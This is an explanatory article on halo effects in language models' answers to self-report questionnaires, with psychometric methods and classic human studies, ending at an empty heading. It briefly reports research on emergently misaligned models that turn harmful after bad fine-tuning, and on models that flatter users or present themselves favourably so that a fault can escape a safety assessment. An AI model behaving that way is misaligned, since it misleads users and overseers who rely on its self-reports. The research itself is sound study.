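# Halo and general-impression effects in language models' answers to self-report questionnaires

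## Self-report questionnaires for language models and the halo problem

A self-report questionnaire is a set of statements or questions about the respondent, each with a fixed range of answers. Psychologists developed such questionnaires for people, and researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out how models differ. Suppose a model rates itself 5 out of 5 on honesty, patience, accuracy and humility. These ratings could give four separate pieces of information about the model, or they could all reflect a single tendency towards self-praise, since all four words are praise. The numbers would be the same in both cases. Psychologists call the second possibility a halo effect, a name that goes back to Edward Thorndike's 1920 study of officers' ratings of soldiers.

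Real answers can look much like the invented ones. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, gave 22 models 464 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as kind and cruel, and had each model place itself between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. The dominant traits of OpenAI's GPT 5.0 included intellectual, cooperative, egalitarian, attentive, clean and "not genocidal". "Attentive" might describe how the model handles a request, but "clean" seems to express only a favorable impression when applied to a language model. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, described itself unfavorably, with lewd, traitorous, demonic and often crying among its dominant traits. Neither list proves a halo effect, because noise or a habit of choosing one side of the scale can also produce strange self-descriptions.

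### How a model fills in a questionnaire

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), the model first receives a general instruction to read a statement and reply with a single number showing how much it agrees. The instruction also says that "there are no correct or incorrect answers". The model then sees an item, which is one statement or question, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The rating scale appears below the item and runs from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Software records the number and opens a new conversation for the next item.

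A model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same item with a 4 one time and a 5 the next. Contreras therefore gave every model each item 30 times and took the mean. For seven of the 25 models, the probability of each possible answer was also available, and the mean of the 30 runs agreed almost perfectly with the mean calculated from those probabilities. Repeating the items averages out random variation but does not correct a bias that is present in all 30 runs.

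Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of a trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less of it. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses the pair "I worry about things" (forward) and "I keep my cool" (reverse) for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Before averaging the answers into a scale score, the researcher reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items, which on a 5-point scale means subtracting them from 6. A model that answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second gets 4 and 6 − 2 = 4, so its neuroticism score is 4. A model that answers 5 to both gets 5 and 6 − 5 = 1, which average to 3, the middle of the scale.

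The researcher also has to decide whether the model sees the items together. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a software package for running such studies, distinguish a battery (all questions in one prompt), a sequential format (one question after another in the same conversation) and a single-item format (a fresh context for each question). The first two present the items jointly, and the third presents them separately. For a 16-question survey, the researchers needed one call to the model and 723 input tokens (word fragments) per simulated respondent with a battery, compared with 16 calls and 4,288 tokens with the single-item format.

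The saving comes with a risk of halo, because earlier answers can influence later ones. In the sequential format, the 5 for honesty is already in the context when the model answers about patience, and in a battery the model writes the second answer straight after the first. Presenting each item separately prevents this influence, so any remaining agreement between answers must come from the model or from the instruction and scale that all the prompts share. Prama and colleagues used a separate call for each of the 464 pairs, so GPT 5.0 could not have come out as "clean" by copying an earlier answer.

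### Traits, dispositions and performance

Most questionnaires given to language models were originally written for people and cover personality traits. The Big Five Inventory, for example, has 44 items on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a paper on software for testing models, reproduces items including "I see myself as someone who does a thorough job". Some statements of this type fit a language model badly, such as "I like to go to parties", which Meyer and colleagues mention.

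Other items describe dispositions that matter in a chatbot, such as refusing harmless requests or flattering the user. Contreras wrote 240 direct statements of this kind, including "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable" and one about expressing agreement with a user's opinion instead of objecting. The wording needed care because every model disagrees with a statement that it does something "unnecessarily", so such an item can't be used to distinguish between models. This is a problem of evaluative loading, which is how good or bad it sounds to agree with an item, apart from what the item describes. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) measured it by collecting ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how desirable each of 98 personality statements would be in an adult.

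Safety researchers have asked models about their dispositions far more directly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, had models judge whether they were honest or dishonest, helpful or unhelpful, harmless or harmful, good or evil, trusted or feared, and aligned or misaligned with the values their developers intend. They collected each judgement in four ways. In one, the model gave its judgement by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one word of the pair.

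Questions about performance concern a particular piece of work. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave models a task and had them return the answer and seven ratings from 1 to 10 in the same reply. The models rated their effort, understanding and ability, how pleasant the task was, and how it affected their goals and self-esteem. The last question was "how confident are you that you solved the task correctly?" A major advantage of performance ratings is that researchers can mark the answer and see whether the confidence was justified, whereas they have no answer key for a self-rating such as "thorough".

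### Halo and the tendencies that resemble it

A general impression is an overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of the thing being rated, and a rater may use it to answer specific questions. The halo effect is the influence of that impression, or of one striking attribute, on ratings of other attributes. For example, a teacher who admires a pupil's essays might give the pupil a higher mark for punctuality without checking the register. An unfavourable impression can lower ratings in the same way.

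Ratings can also correlate because the attributes themselves do. A model that knows more may be both more accurate and better at spotting its own mistakes, so its ratings on both should be high. The correlation that comes from the attributes is called true halo, and any correlation beyond that is illusory halo. If accuracy and patience were actually correlated at 0.3 across models, but the models' self-ratings of the two were correlated at 0.8, the excess of 0.5 would be illusory. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, make a similar distinction between actual correlations among dimensions and the effect of the rater's general impression.

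The real correlation is seldom known. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) considered the confusion between true and illusory halo serious enough to propose a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. The same problem arises in Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, which trained GPT-4.1 further on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. Before this training, the model rated itself close to the good end of all six pairs. Afterwards, its ratings had moved towards the bad end on every pair, to between 0.56 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is worst. This joint movement looks like a change in a single general impression, but some of it is probably true halo, because the training also made the model's replies much more harmful on a set of prompts written to provoke abusive language, stereotyping or harmful advice. It is impossible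 to say how much, since the test of its replies gave only a single harmfulness score, without separate scores for honesty or helpfulness.

Directional response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one option label, whatever the item says. In Meyer and colleagues' study, five of 56 models returned the same number for every item of a 300-item personality inventory. If that number were 5, such a model would appear extremely honest on four statements of the form "I am honest". Reverse-keyed items reveal the bias, because the model would agree just as strongly that it worries and that it keeps its cool. A model with a favourable impression of itself would answer more coherently, agreeing that it keeps its cool and disagreeing that it worries.

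Socially desirable responding means giving answers that make the respondent look good. Psychologists test for it in people with statements that few could honestly endorse without exception. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from a 1960 scale, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", and describes a test in which models marked statements about themselves as true or false. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) found that Big Five scores for GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 were skewed towards the desirable ends. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes models that avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

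Socially desirable responding is easy to confuse with a favourable halo, and on four flattering items the two produce identical answers. They differ in principle because socially desirable responding requires only a sense of which answer to each item sounds better, not an overall judgement of the self. It also cannot explain a model that describes itself as traitorous and demonic.

A model's "general impression" is a pattern in its answers in which ratings of different attributes rise and fall together, as they would if they all came from a single evaluation. The term does not imply that the model feels or believes anything about itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly treat their seven ratings as "functional signals" and leave open whether any self-monitoring produces them.

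### Correlation, alpha and factor analysis

Detecting a halo effect requires looking at how answers vary together, so a single model's four 5s can neither establish one nor rule it out. The basic measure is the correlation, a number between −1 and +1. It is positive if models that rate themselves above average on honesty also tend to rate themselves above average on patience, negative if one rating tends to fall as the other rises, and near 0 if the two have no straight-line relation. To study traits, researchers usually compare many models. To study performance, they need only one, because it can rate its ability and its confidence on hundreds of tasks. In both cases the ratings must vary, because if every model gave itself a 5 on everything, the correlations would be undefined, however strongly the models tended to praise themselves.

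Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of one scale go together. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of $k$ items whose average correlation with one another is $\bar r$, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

A long scale can reach a good alpha even when its items are loosely related. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80, while twenty items with an average correlation of 0.2 give 0.83. Contreras's five scales all scored 0.93 or more. A high alpha shows that the items correlate, but not why. Meyer and colleagues point out that a response bias can make items correlate, just as a shared trait can. A general impression can do the same. If one evaluation drove all the answers, an honesty scale and a patience scale would each have an excellent alpha, and so would a meaningless scale made by mixing the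 two.

Discriminant validity, evidence that scales meant to measure different things do so, would justify treating honesty and patience as two scales. Researchers often look for it with factor analysis, which searches for a smaller number of dimensions, called factors, that could explain the correlations between all pairs of items. Each item has a loading on each factor, which expresses how closely the item follows that factor. If honesty items load on one factor and patience items on another, that suggests the scales measure different things. A factor on which most or all items load is called a general factor.

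In most of the 12 models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied, ratings of effort, understanding, ability and confidence formed one factor, while ratings of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem formed another. In the smallest models, all seven ratings formed a single factor. A halo effect would produce a general factor like this, but true halo and directional response bias can also produce one, and the loadings don't distinguish between these causes.

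### Reading the answers one dimension at a time

People who use these questionnaires mostly interpret each dimension separately. Prama and colleagues turn each model's answers into a character card with its leading traits and nearest fictional characters (for GPT 5.0, the android Data from *Star Trek*). Vaugrante and colleagues suggest asking models about their safety-relevant dispositions during and after training, to supplement behavioural tests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose that systems use self-ratings to decide when to pass a question to a person or a stronger model. The systems would use reported effort for reasoning tasks and reported ability or confidence for factual recall.

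Such readings assume that each dimension provides separate information, and a general impression would undermine them in ways that are easy to miss. A developer who sees 4.8 for honesty and 4.1 for caution may conclude that the model is somewhat reckless, when the gap reflects only that "cautious" is fainter praise than "honest". Four favourable answers may provide little more evidence than one. In a safety assessment, the greater danger is missing a specific fault in a model that otherwise behaves well, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. If the overall evaluation is good, the answer to the question about flattery will be good too, even if that is the only question written to detect the fault.

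## Why answers to different questions agree: one impression and its rivals

### Three accounts of the halo effect

A halo effect can arise in at least three ways. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) illustrates them with examiners who mark a performance on several criteria. An examiner may form an overall impression of the candidate and let it affect the mark for every criterion (the general impression model). One striking feature, such as legible handwriting, may dominate the examiner's view and affect the other marks (the salient dimension model). Or the examiner may fail to distinguish between the criteria because they are tired or unfamiliar with the scoring guidelines (the inadequate discrimination model).

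Lüttin's master's thesis, *Halo Effects in Consumer Surveys* (2012), draws the three models as causal diagrams. In the general impression model, arrows run from the impression to each rating. In the salient dimension model, an arrow runs from the rating of the striking attribute to the other ratings. In the inadequate discrimination model, arrows cross from the real standing on each attribute to the rating of the other.

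These diagrams lead to different predictions. Suppose language models rate their own honesty, patience and accuracy, and accuracy is the striking attribute. If a general impression drives the ratings, the correlation between honesty and patience should fall to its real level among models with the same overall impression of themselves. If accuracy drives them, the correlation should fall to that level among models with the same accuracy rating, and a change in a model's patience should not affect its accuracy rating. If the models distinguish poorly between attributes, neither comparison will bring the correlation down to its real level. In that case, the ratings should agree most for attributes that are easy to confuse, such as honesty and sincerity, and a real improvement in one should raise the ratings of both.

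Charles Lance and his colleagues compared the three models on human raters. In *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) found the general impression model the most defensible but suspected that other kinds of halo might occur in other settings. In *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal Models*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) therefore tried to create settings that favored each model in turn. General impression halo appeared even in the conditions designed to induce the other kinds, so Lance and his colleagues concluded that halo is a single phenomenon, the influence of a general impression on ratings of specific qualities.

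That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result, since an attempt to make one attribute striking can fail because it was too weak. Lüttin also doubts that the distinction is very useful in surveys, because all three processes raise the correlations between ratings and can operate together. For example, a respondent who doesn't distinguish well between attributes has more reason to rely on an overall impression. The salient dimension model is still relevant to language models, because when a model answers several questions in one conversation, its first answer could act as the striking attribute for the later ones.

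### Rival explanations

Ratings can also agree without a halo effect. In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) distinguish five mechanisms. Only one, the rater's attitude towards the person, is a halo effect. The other four are a common cause of two real characteristics, an effect of one characteristic on the other, overlap in the meaning of the words, and a habit of using the response scale in a certain way.

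True halo arises when two characteristics share a cause or when one causes the other. A brain injury can cause both headaches and dizziness, so ratings of the two symptoms will correlate. A person who gets into fights may lose jobs as a result, so ratings of aggression and unstable employment will correlate too.

Leising and colleagues express each mechanism as a product of path coefficients, which measure the strength of each causal step. Suppose every step has a strength of 0.7. An attitude affects each of the two ratings in one step, so it produces a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A common cause affects two real characteristics, each of which then affects its own rating, so there are four steps and the correlation is only 0.24. Real connections between attributes therefore tend to show up weakly in ratings, unless the steps are very strong.

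Experiments also suggest that correlations between ratings are a poor guide to the real correlations. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between the rated dimensions varied widely. Only extreme differences in the real correlations produced reliable differences in the correlations between ratings, and people overestimated the real correlation only when it was small. Solomonson and Lance found no relation between the real correlations and the size of the halo error, whether they analysed individuals or groups.

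#### Overlap in meaning

Judgments of how "punctual" and how "reliable" someone is may correlate because both depend on the same fact, how many minutes late the person usually arrives. The correlation will be less than perfect, because "reliable" also covers other things, such as returning borrowed items. Leising and colleagues distinguish this from a common cause, where two different facts exist before anyone judges them.

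According to Leising and colleagues, the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade showed in 1965 that people's ratings of how similar pairs of trait words were in meaning predicted the results of factor analyses almost perfectly, so there was hardly any need to have anyone rate an actual person. D'Andrade later developed the argument with Richard Shweder. Arnulf and colleagues (2014) and others have since shown that software can estimate some properties of questionnaire items, including their similarity. The trait words D'Andrade used were fairly abstract, and it is not yet clear how well the result holds for items that describe concrete behaviour.

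This rival explanation matters especially for language models, which learn about traits mainly from text. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, used a language model to convert 2,818 trait adjectives into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and sorted the words into six clusters. The tightest cluster included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which are all undesirable even though some, such as "unattractive" and "incompetent", have little else to do with each other. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five words start with a negative prefix, and Bouguettaya and Stuart suspect that basic features of the words shaped the clusters. They also cite van der Linden and colleagues (2025), who used language models on a large body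 of internet text and found one dominant dimension that ran from undesirable to desirable traits. If that is right, good traits go together in the text itself, and a model could reproduce the pattern even if it had no evaluation of itself.

Having different people rate different traits can narrow down why the ratings correlate. If one person rates punctuality and another rates reliability, a correlation between their ratings can't come from one rater's private grudge or habit of giving high numbers. It can still come from overlap in what the two traits mean, or from an attitude that most raters share towards the person. A self-report can't be divided this way because the respondent is both the rater and the person rated.

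#### Response bias, desirability and copying

Directional response bias makes answers to statements with opposite meanings correlate positively across respondents. In Meyer and colleagues' study, some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a trained habit of agreeing with people can't easily explain the bias.

Socially desirable responding and a favourable impression produce much the same answers, so a good test would change one cause but not the other. An experimenter should be able to change the impression by giving new evidence about the respondent's merits, or change the wish to look good by changing who will read the answers. Leising and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Zimmermann and colleagues that changed people's attitudes towards those they rated. Participants watched videos of strangers and judged their behaviour, and those who had been told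 that the strangers had rated them badly gave much more negative ratings in return. The study did not examine whether the ratings also became more correlated, as would be expected from a halo effect.

Another possible explanation for agreement between a language model's answers is that the model copies from earlier answers in the same context. Lüttin distinguishes two similar effects in people. In content carry-over, beliefs that a person retrieved for one question remain easy to recall and influence the next answer. In response carry-over, the person saves effort by giving the same response again. A language model might repeat a number, which would look like response bias, or continue the flattering character that its first answers established, which would look like halo. Either way, the agreement should depend on the order of the questions.

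Meyer and colleagues varied whether models could see the preceding items. In both arrangements, a questionnaire's items correlated strongly when nearly all pointed in the same direction and hardly at all when half were reverse-keyed. Copying earlier answers therefore isn't necessary for directional response bias. The comparison doesn't show how much copying adds to a general impression. Finding that out would require measuring the impression separately.

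### A formula for one answer

It is easier to see which of these explanations a questionnaire can separate if each has its own term. The answer $x_{ij}$ of respondent $i$ to item $j$ can be written as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j t_i + e_j g_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, and $t_i$ is how far the respondent lies above or below the midpoint on the trait. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. The general impression $g_i$ is positive if favourable and negative if unfavourable, and $e_j$ is the item's evaluative loading, which is positive if agreeing sounds good. The response bias $b_i$ raises or lowers all the answers by the same amount, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Meyer and colleagues use the same formula without the impression term.

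The remaining explanations need no new terms, but they change how the existing terms behave. If two traits really covary, the $t$ of one correlates with the $t$ of the other. If two scales overlap in meaning, their items depend partly on the same $t$. Socially desirable responding enters through $e_j$, just as the impression does, so $g_i$ stands for both together unless an experiment separates them. With copying, the noise in one answer is no longer independent of the noise in the next.

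### What reverse keying removes

Take a scale from 1 to 5 with two items for honesty, "I tell the truth" (forward-keyed) and "I mislead people" (reverse-keyed). Agreement with the first sounds good and agreement with the second sounds bad, so let their evaluative loadings be +1 and −1. Ignoring noise, the answers to the forward item $F$ and the reverse item $R$ are

$$F = m + t + g + b, \qquad R = m - t - g + b.$$

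Half the difference between the two answers, $(F-R)/2$, equals $t + g$, which doesn't include the response bias. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, equals the bias alone, $b$. But no combination of the two answers can separate the trait $t$ from the impression $g$, because they change sign together.

Two invented models illustrate the problem. The first is only slightly more honest than the midpoint ($t = 0.5$) but has a favourable general impression of itself ($g = 1$). The second is much more honest ($t = 1.5$) and has no general impression of itself ($g = 0$). Both have a response bias of 0.5. The first model answers 3 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5 to the forward item and 3 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 2 to the reverse item. The second answers 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 and 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. A researcher would correctly find the same response bias in both models but would wrongly give them the same honesty score.

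Adding more items of this kind doesn't separate the trait from the general impression. This is also true for traits such as neuroticism, where the forward-keyed items are the unflattering ones, because the trait and the impression are still tied just as closely, only with the opposite sign. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that socially desirable answers appear as trait variance in their analysis. Their test for response bias, the correlation between the averages of forward and reverse items, therefore compares the bias with trait and impression combined.

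### How one impression links unrelated traits

Now suppose that a questionnaire has an honesty scale and a patience scale, both with balanced keying of the kind just described and enough items for the noise to average out. The scores are $t_1 + g$ for honesty and $t_2 + g$ for patience. Suppose also that honesty, patience and the general impression are completely unrelated and each has a variance of 1 across models. The impression then supplies half the variance of each scale. The only thing the scores share is $g$, so their covariance is 1, and the correlation is

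$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\sqrt{\bigl(\operatorname{Var}(t_1)+\operatorname{Var}(g)\bigr)\bigl(\operatorname{Var}(t_2)+\operatorname{Var}(g)\bigr)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.5.$$

In this example, honesty and patience are unrelated, yet their self-report scales have a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would consider moderate and perhaps interesting. If the impression accounted for 80% of the variance of each scale, the correlation would be 0.8. The correlation would be negative if one scale were flattering and the other unflattering, such as honesty and jealousy.

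Averaging over many items can increase the influence of self-esteem on the score. Leising and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that asks people whether they are good or bad at various unrelated things. The separate skills tend to cancel out in the total, while self-esteem affects every answer in the same direction. If skill and self-esteem have equal variance in each item, self-esteem accounts for half the variance of a single item but 10/11, or 91%, of the variance of a ten-item total. Two such ten-item questionnaires, covering twenty unrelated skills between them, would correlate at 0.91, and both would appear very reliable.

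Subtracting each respondent's overall rating from the specific ones removes some of the information that the researcher wanted to keep, because an overall rating is partly based on real merits. *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* criticises a proposal to do this with ratings of workers, because the proposal treats any relation between specific qualities and overall performance as error.

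### Four words for one trait

In 1967, the psychologist Dean Peabody found a better way to separate description from evaluation, by choosing words in which the two don't always go together. Someone who avoids risks can be called cautious or timid, and someone who takes them can be called bold or rash. "Cautious" and "bold" are both compliments but have opposite meanings, while "cautious" and "timid" describe similar behaviour but only "cautious" is a compliment.

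Suppose a language model rates how well each word describes it on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The last column uses the formula above to break each answer into midpoint, trait and impression, in that order.

| Word | Approach to risk | Tone | Answer | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Avoids it | Favourable | 6 | 4 + 0.5 + 1.5 |
| Timid | Avoids it | Unfavourable | 3 | 4 + 0.5 − 1.5 |
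| Bold | Takes it | Favourable | 5 | 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 |
| Rash | Takes it | Unfavourable | 2 | 4 − 0.5 − 1.5 |

To measure the trait, add the answers to the two cautious-type words, subtract the answers to the two bold-type words, and divide by four:

$$\frac{6+3-5-2}{4} = 0.5.$$

Each total contains one compliment and one criticism, so the impression cancels out. To measure the impression, compare the two favourable words with the two unfavourable ones:

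$$\frac{6+5-3-2}{4} = 1.5.$$

This time the trait cancels out when all four answers are averaged, so the response bias is that average minus the midpoint, 16/4 − 4 = 0. The model's answers lean slightly towards caution and describe it rather favourably, but they show no tendency towards high or low numbers.

An ordinary scale with "cautious" as the forward-keyed item and "rash" as the reverse-keyed one would have given a caution score of (6 − 2)/2 = 2 above the midpoint, of which 1.5 is due to the general impression. A model that really is very cautious and has no general impression of itself could have given the same answers of 6 and 2. But it would also answer 6 to "timid" and 2 to "bold", so including those two words distinguishes the two cases.

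The cancellation is exact only if the words are equally strong in tone. If "timid" were half as unfavourable as "rash", while "cautious" and "bold" were equally favourable, one eighth of the impression would remain in the trait score. That is small enough to be harmless here, but the error would grow if several words were uneven in the same direction. A researcher can have people rate the words beforehand and choose sets that match in strength.

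Some traits may not allow such a set. In *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), Peabody explains that the 1967 study left out adjectives whose descriptive and evaluative aspects could not be separated, and that the later study brought back adjectives about achievement and affiliation. Honesty is a difficult case because, although "tactless" is an unflattering word for someone who tells the truth and "diplomatic" is a flattering word for someone who sometimes avoids it, there is no obvious flattering word for someone who lies. Questionnaires about the safety of language models contain many such traits, so Peabody's design suits some of their questions better than others.

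#### What the evaluation score means

A single set of four words cannot show that an impression is general, because the model in the example might rate only its handling of risk favorably. If a general impression affects the answers, the evaluation scores from sets on unrelated traits should rise and fall together across respondents. Leising and colleagues describe a study by Pettersson and colleagues (2012) that used 30 such sets with people. In that study, the general factor of personality grouped words that had the same tone but opposite meanings.

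A model can also deserve a high evaluation score. One that takes worthwhile risks and avoids others might reasonably call itself cautious and bold, but not timid or rash. It would give the answers 6, 3, 5 and 2 without exaggerating. Leising and colleagues report a similar point by McCrae and Costa, who argued in 1983 that some people make a better overall impression for good reason, so statistical corrections for social desirability remove valid information. Peabody's design separates evaluation from description, but only outside evidence can show whether the evaluation is accurate.

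Separating evaluation from description is still useful. In *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, Peabody (1968) found that groups tended to disagree in their evaluations of each other but agreed on the descriptions, for example that Americans were assertive and Filipinos were unassertive. Scales that mixed evaluation with description could have made this look like disagreement about what the groups were like. In *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception*, Peabody (1970) concluded that for many traits, evaluation and description were of comparable importance in explaining which traits went together. A general impression should therefore not be assumed to explain every correlation.

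### What varies in a study of language models

Correlations describe differences between cases, which are usually people in studies of people, but it is less clear what should count as a case in studies of language models. Meyer and colleagues treat each model as one respondent and leave open what a "model individual" is. Other studies use repeated runs of one model, different tasks, or personas that the researcher assigns. The impression $g_i$ means something different for each kind of case.

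When the cases are models, they may not be independent. Meyer and colleagues count different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents because each is a distinct trained system. But models in a family come from the same developer and may share much of their training data, so a few families with many models could determine a correlation that appears to be based on dozens of cases.

When one model is run repeatedly and each question gets a fresh context, the seventh answer about honesty has no connection with the seventh answer about patience, so any correlation between them would be accidental. Correlations across runs are meaningful only if the model answers several questions in the same run, which makes copying possible again. If the software always picks the most probable answer, as in Meyer and colleagues' study, the runs may not vary at all.

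When a model rates its performance on many tasks, each task is a case. An easy task may raise both its ability rating and its confidence, so real covariation is a serious rival explanation. The model's impression is also of a particular attempt and may not carry over to the next one. Human ratings give some reason to expect this. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, measured how stable halo errors were across sets of ratings. The average stability coefficient was only 0.20 when the observed behaviour changed, and 0.18 when the people rated changed as well, but halo errors were moderately stable when raters saw the same people in the same recordings. A halo found on one set of tasks may therefore depend as much on those tasks as on the model.

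Answers given under assigned personas vary a lot because the researcher assigns different personas. If the prompt describes a kind person and the model answers that this person is also honest and patient, the correlation shows which traits the model associates with kindness. This halo effect may be interesting, but it is in the model's portrayal of a character and does not show that the model has one overall evaluation of itself when no persona is assigned.

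#### A self-portrait that all models share

Suppose four models rate themselves from 1 to 7. Their honesty ratings are 6, 6, 7 and 7, and their patience ratings are 6, 7, 6 and 7. All the ratings are high, but the correlation between honesty and patience is 0 because each honesty rating occurs once with each patience rating. Now suppose the same favourable impression had raised every model's answers by 2.5 points. Without it, the ratings would have been 3.5 and 4.5 instead of 6 and 7, and the correlation would still have been 0. An impression that is equal for all models raises the averages but doesn't change the differences between models, so no correlation or factor analysis across models can detect it.

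Similar goals among developers and similar training could easily give chatbots a shared self-portrait of this kind. Even if the portraits differ a little, the correlations will understate their influence. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants Of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, found that all factors became smaller when they restricted a sample to people whom others viewed about equally favourably. Eckes and Jin mention a related difficulty with human examiners, common rater halo, in which the same features of a performance influence all the raters in a similar way, so comparing the raters with each other would not reveal it.

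Average answers can reveal a favourable impression that the correlations miss because the models share it. If models have such an impression, they should on average agree more with items that sound better, even when those items describe opposite behaviour. With sets like cautious, timid, bold and rash, the evaluation score would be above zero for nearly every model and every trait, even if the models barely differed from one another.

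## Halo in people's ratings of workers and brands

### Officers rating their men

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, a short paper about army officers' ratings of their subordinates. The officers rated each man's physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately. Bingham and Freyd's early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports some of Thorndike's correlations. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Eight judges rated the same men on general ability as an officer and on flying ability, a much narrower skill, and the two ratings correlated at 0.67 on average.

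Thorndike described such correlations as "too high and too even". The evenness is the stronger sign of halo. Intelligence probably helps a person to lead but has little to do with a strong body, so its real correlation with leadership should be much larger than with physique. In the judge's ratings, the two correlations differed by only 0.07. A general impression could explain this, because it would raise every correlation by a similar amount. For three other raters, the average correlations of physique with intelligence, leadership and character were lower, at 0.31, 0.39 and 0.28, but also similar to each other.

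A habit of giving high marks can't explain the correlations in the single judge's ratings, since it would have raised all 137 cadets' ratings equally. Real connections between the traits are harder to rule out. For example, older cadets might have been both stronger and more used to leading. Thorndike's argument depends on how large he expected the real correlations to be, and later researchers debated that expectation for decades. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) mention two earlier authors who had noticed the phenomenon, but count Thorndike's paper among the first landmarks in research on the quality of ratings.

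### One instructor, two interviews

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *The Halo Effect* that correlations between ratings do not establish that a halo effect exists. People with pleasant personalities may really be better looking. Differences in taste can also link two ratings. They imagine a football player who likes hearty, brawny men and a drama student who likes witty, lean ones. If heartiness tends to go with brawn and wit with leanness, each student will rate the men they find likable as good-looking too, although neither judgement has influenced the other.

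An experiment can avoid these problems by changing the impression while everything else stays the same. Earlier experiments had mostly given people too little information. In one from 1970, participants credited attractive strangers with better personalities, but they had to guess because they had only photographs. Landy and Sigall (1974) removed the need to guess by giving male students a whole essay to mark, with a photograph of its supposed author attached. A well-written essay averaged 6.7 out of 9 with an attractive woman's photograph and 5.9 with an unattractive woman's. For a poor essay, the averages were 5.2 and 2.7. However, Landy and Sigall varied one attribute of the author, her looks, rather than an overall evaluation of her.

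Nisbett and Wilson varied the overall evaluation by showing 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute videotaped interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked French accent. Half the students saw him answer warmly, saying for instance that he enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him answer the same questions coldly, saying that he gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students first rated how much they would like him as a teacher, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

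Average liking was 5.48 on the 8-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of those who saw the warm version found his accent appealing and half found it irritating, while the great majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

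The instructor might have smiled more when he was acting warmly, which would have made him look better. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the two interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both. Silent interviews could not test his accent, and they acknowledge that he might have spoken less harshly in the warm role, so the result for accent is weaker than those for appearance and mannerisms.

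The rating scale is another limitation. The students rated how appealing the accent was, not how strong it was, so the experiment shows that liking changed their evaluation of each attribute, but not that they would have described the accent differently. They also rated their overall liking first, and some may have wanted their later answers to match it.

#### Raters who deny the influence

After the ratings, the researchers asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his attributes, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 students whether the attributes had affected their liking. Those who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had all made them like him less, although the experiment had created an influence in the opposite direction.

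Many students held to their denials in conversation afterwards. One insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". Nisbett and Wilson concede that the students who saw the cold version may have been partly right, because the instructor's looks and accent could have been unattractive in themselves. But then the students who saw the warm version were wrong to think that these attributes had no effect on them. Either way, asking raters whether an impression affected their answers is a poor test for halo.

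### The dispute over job-performance ratings

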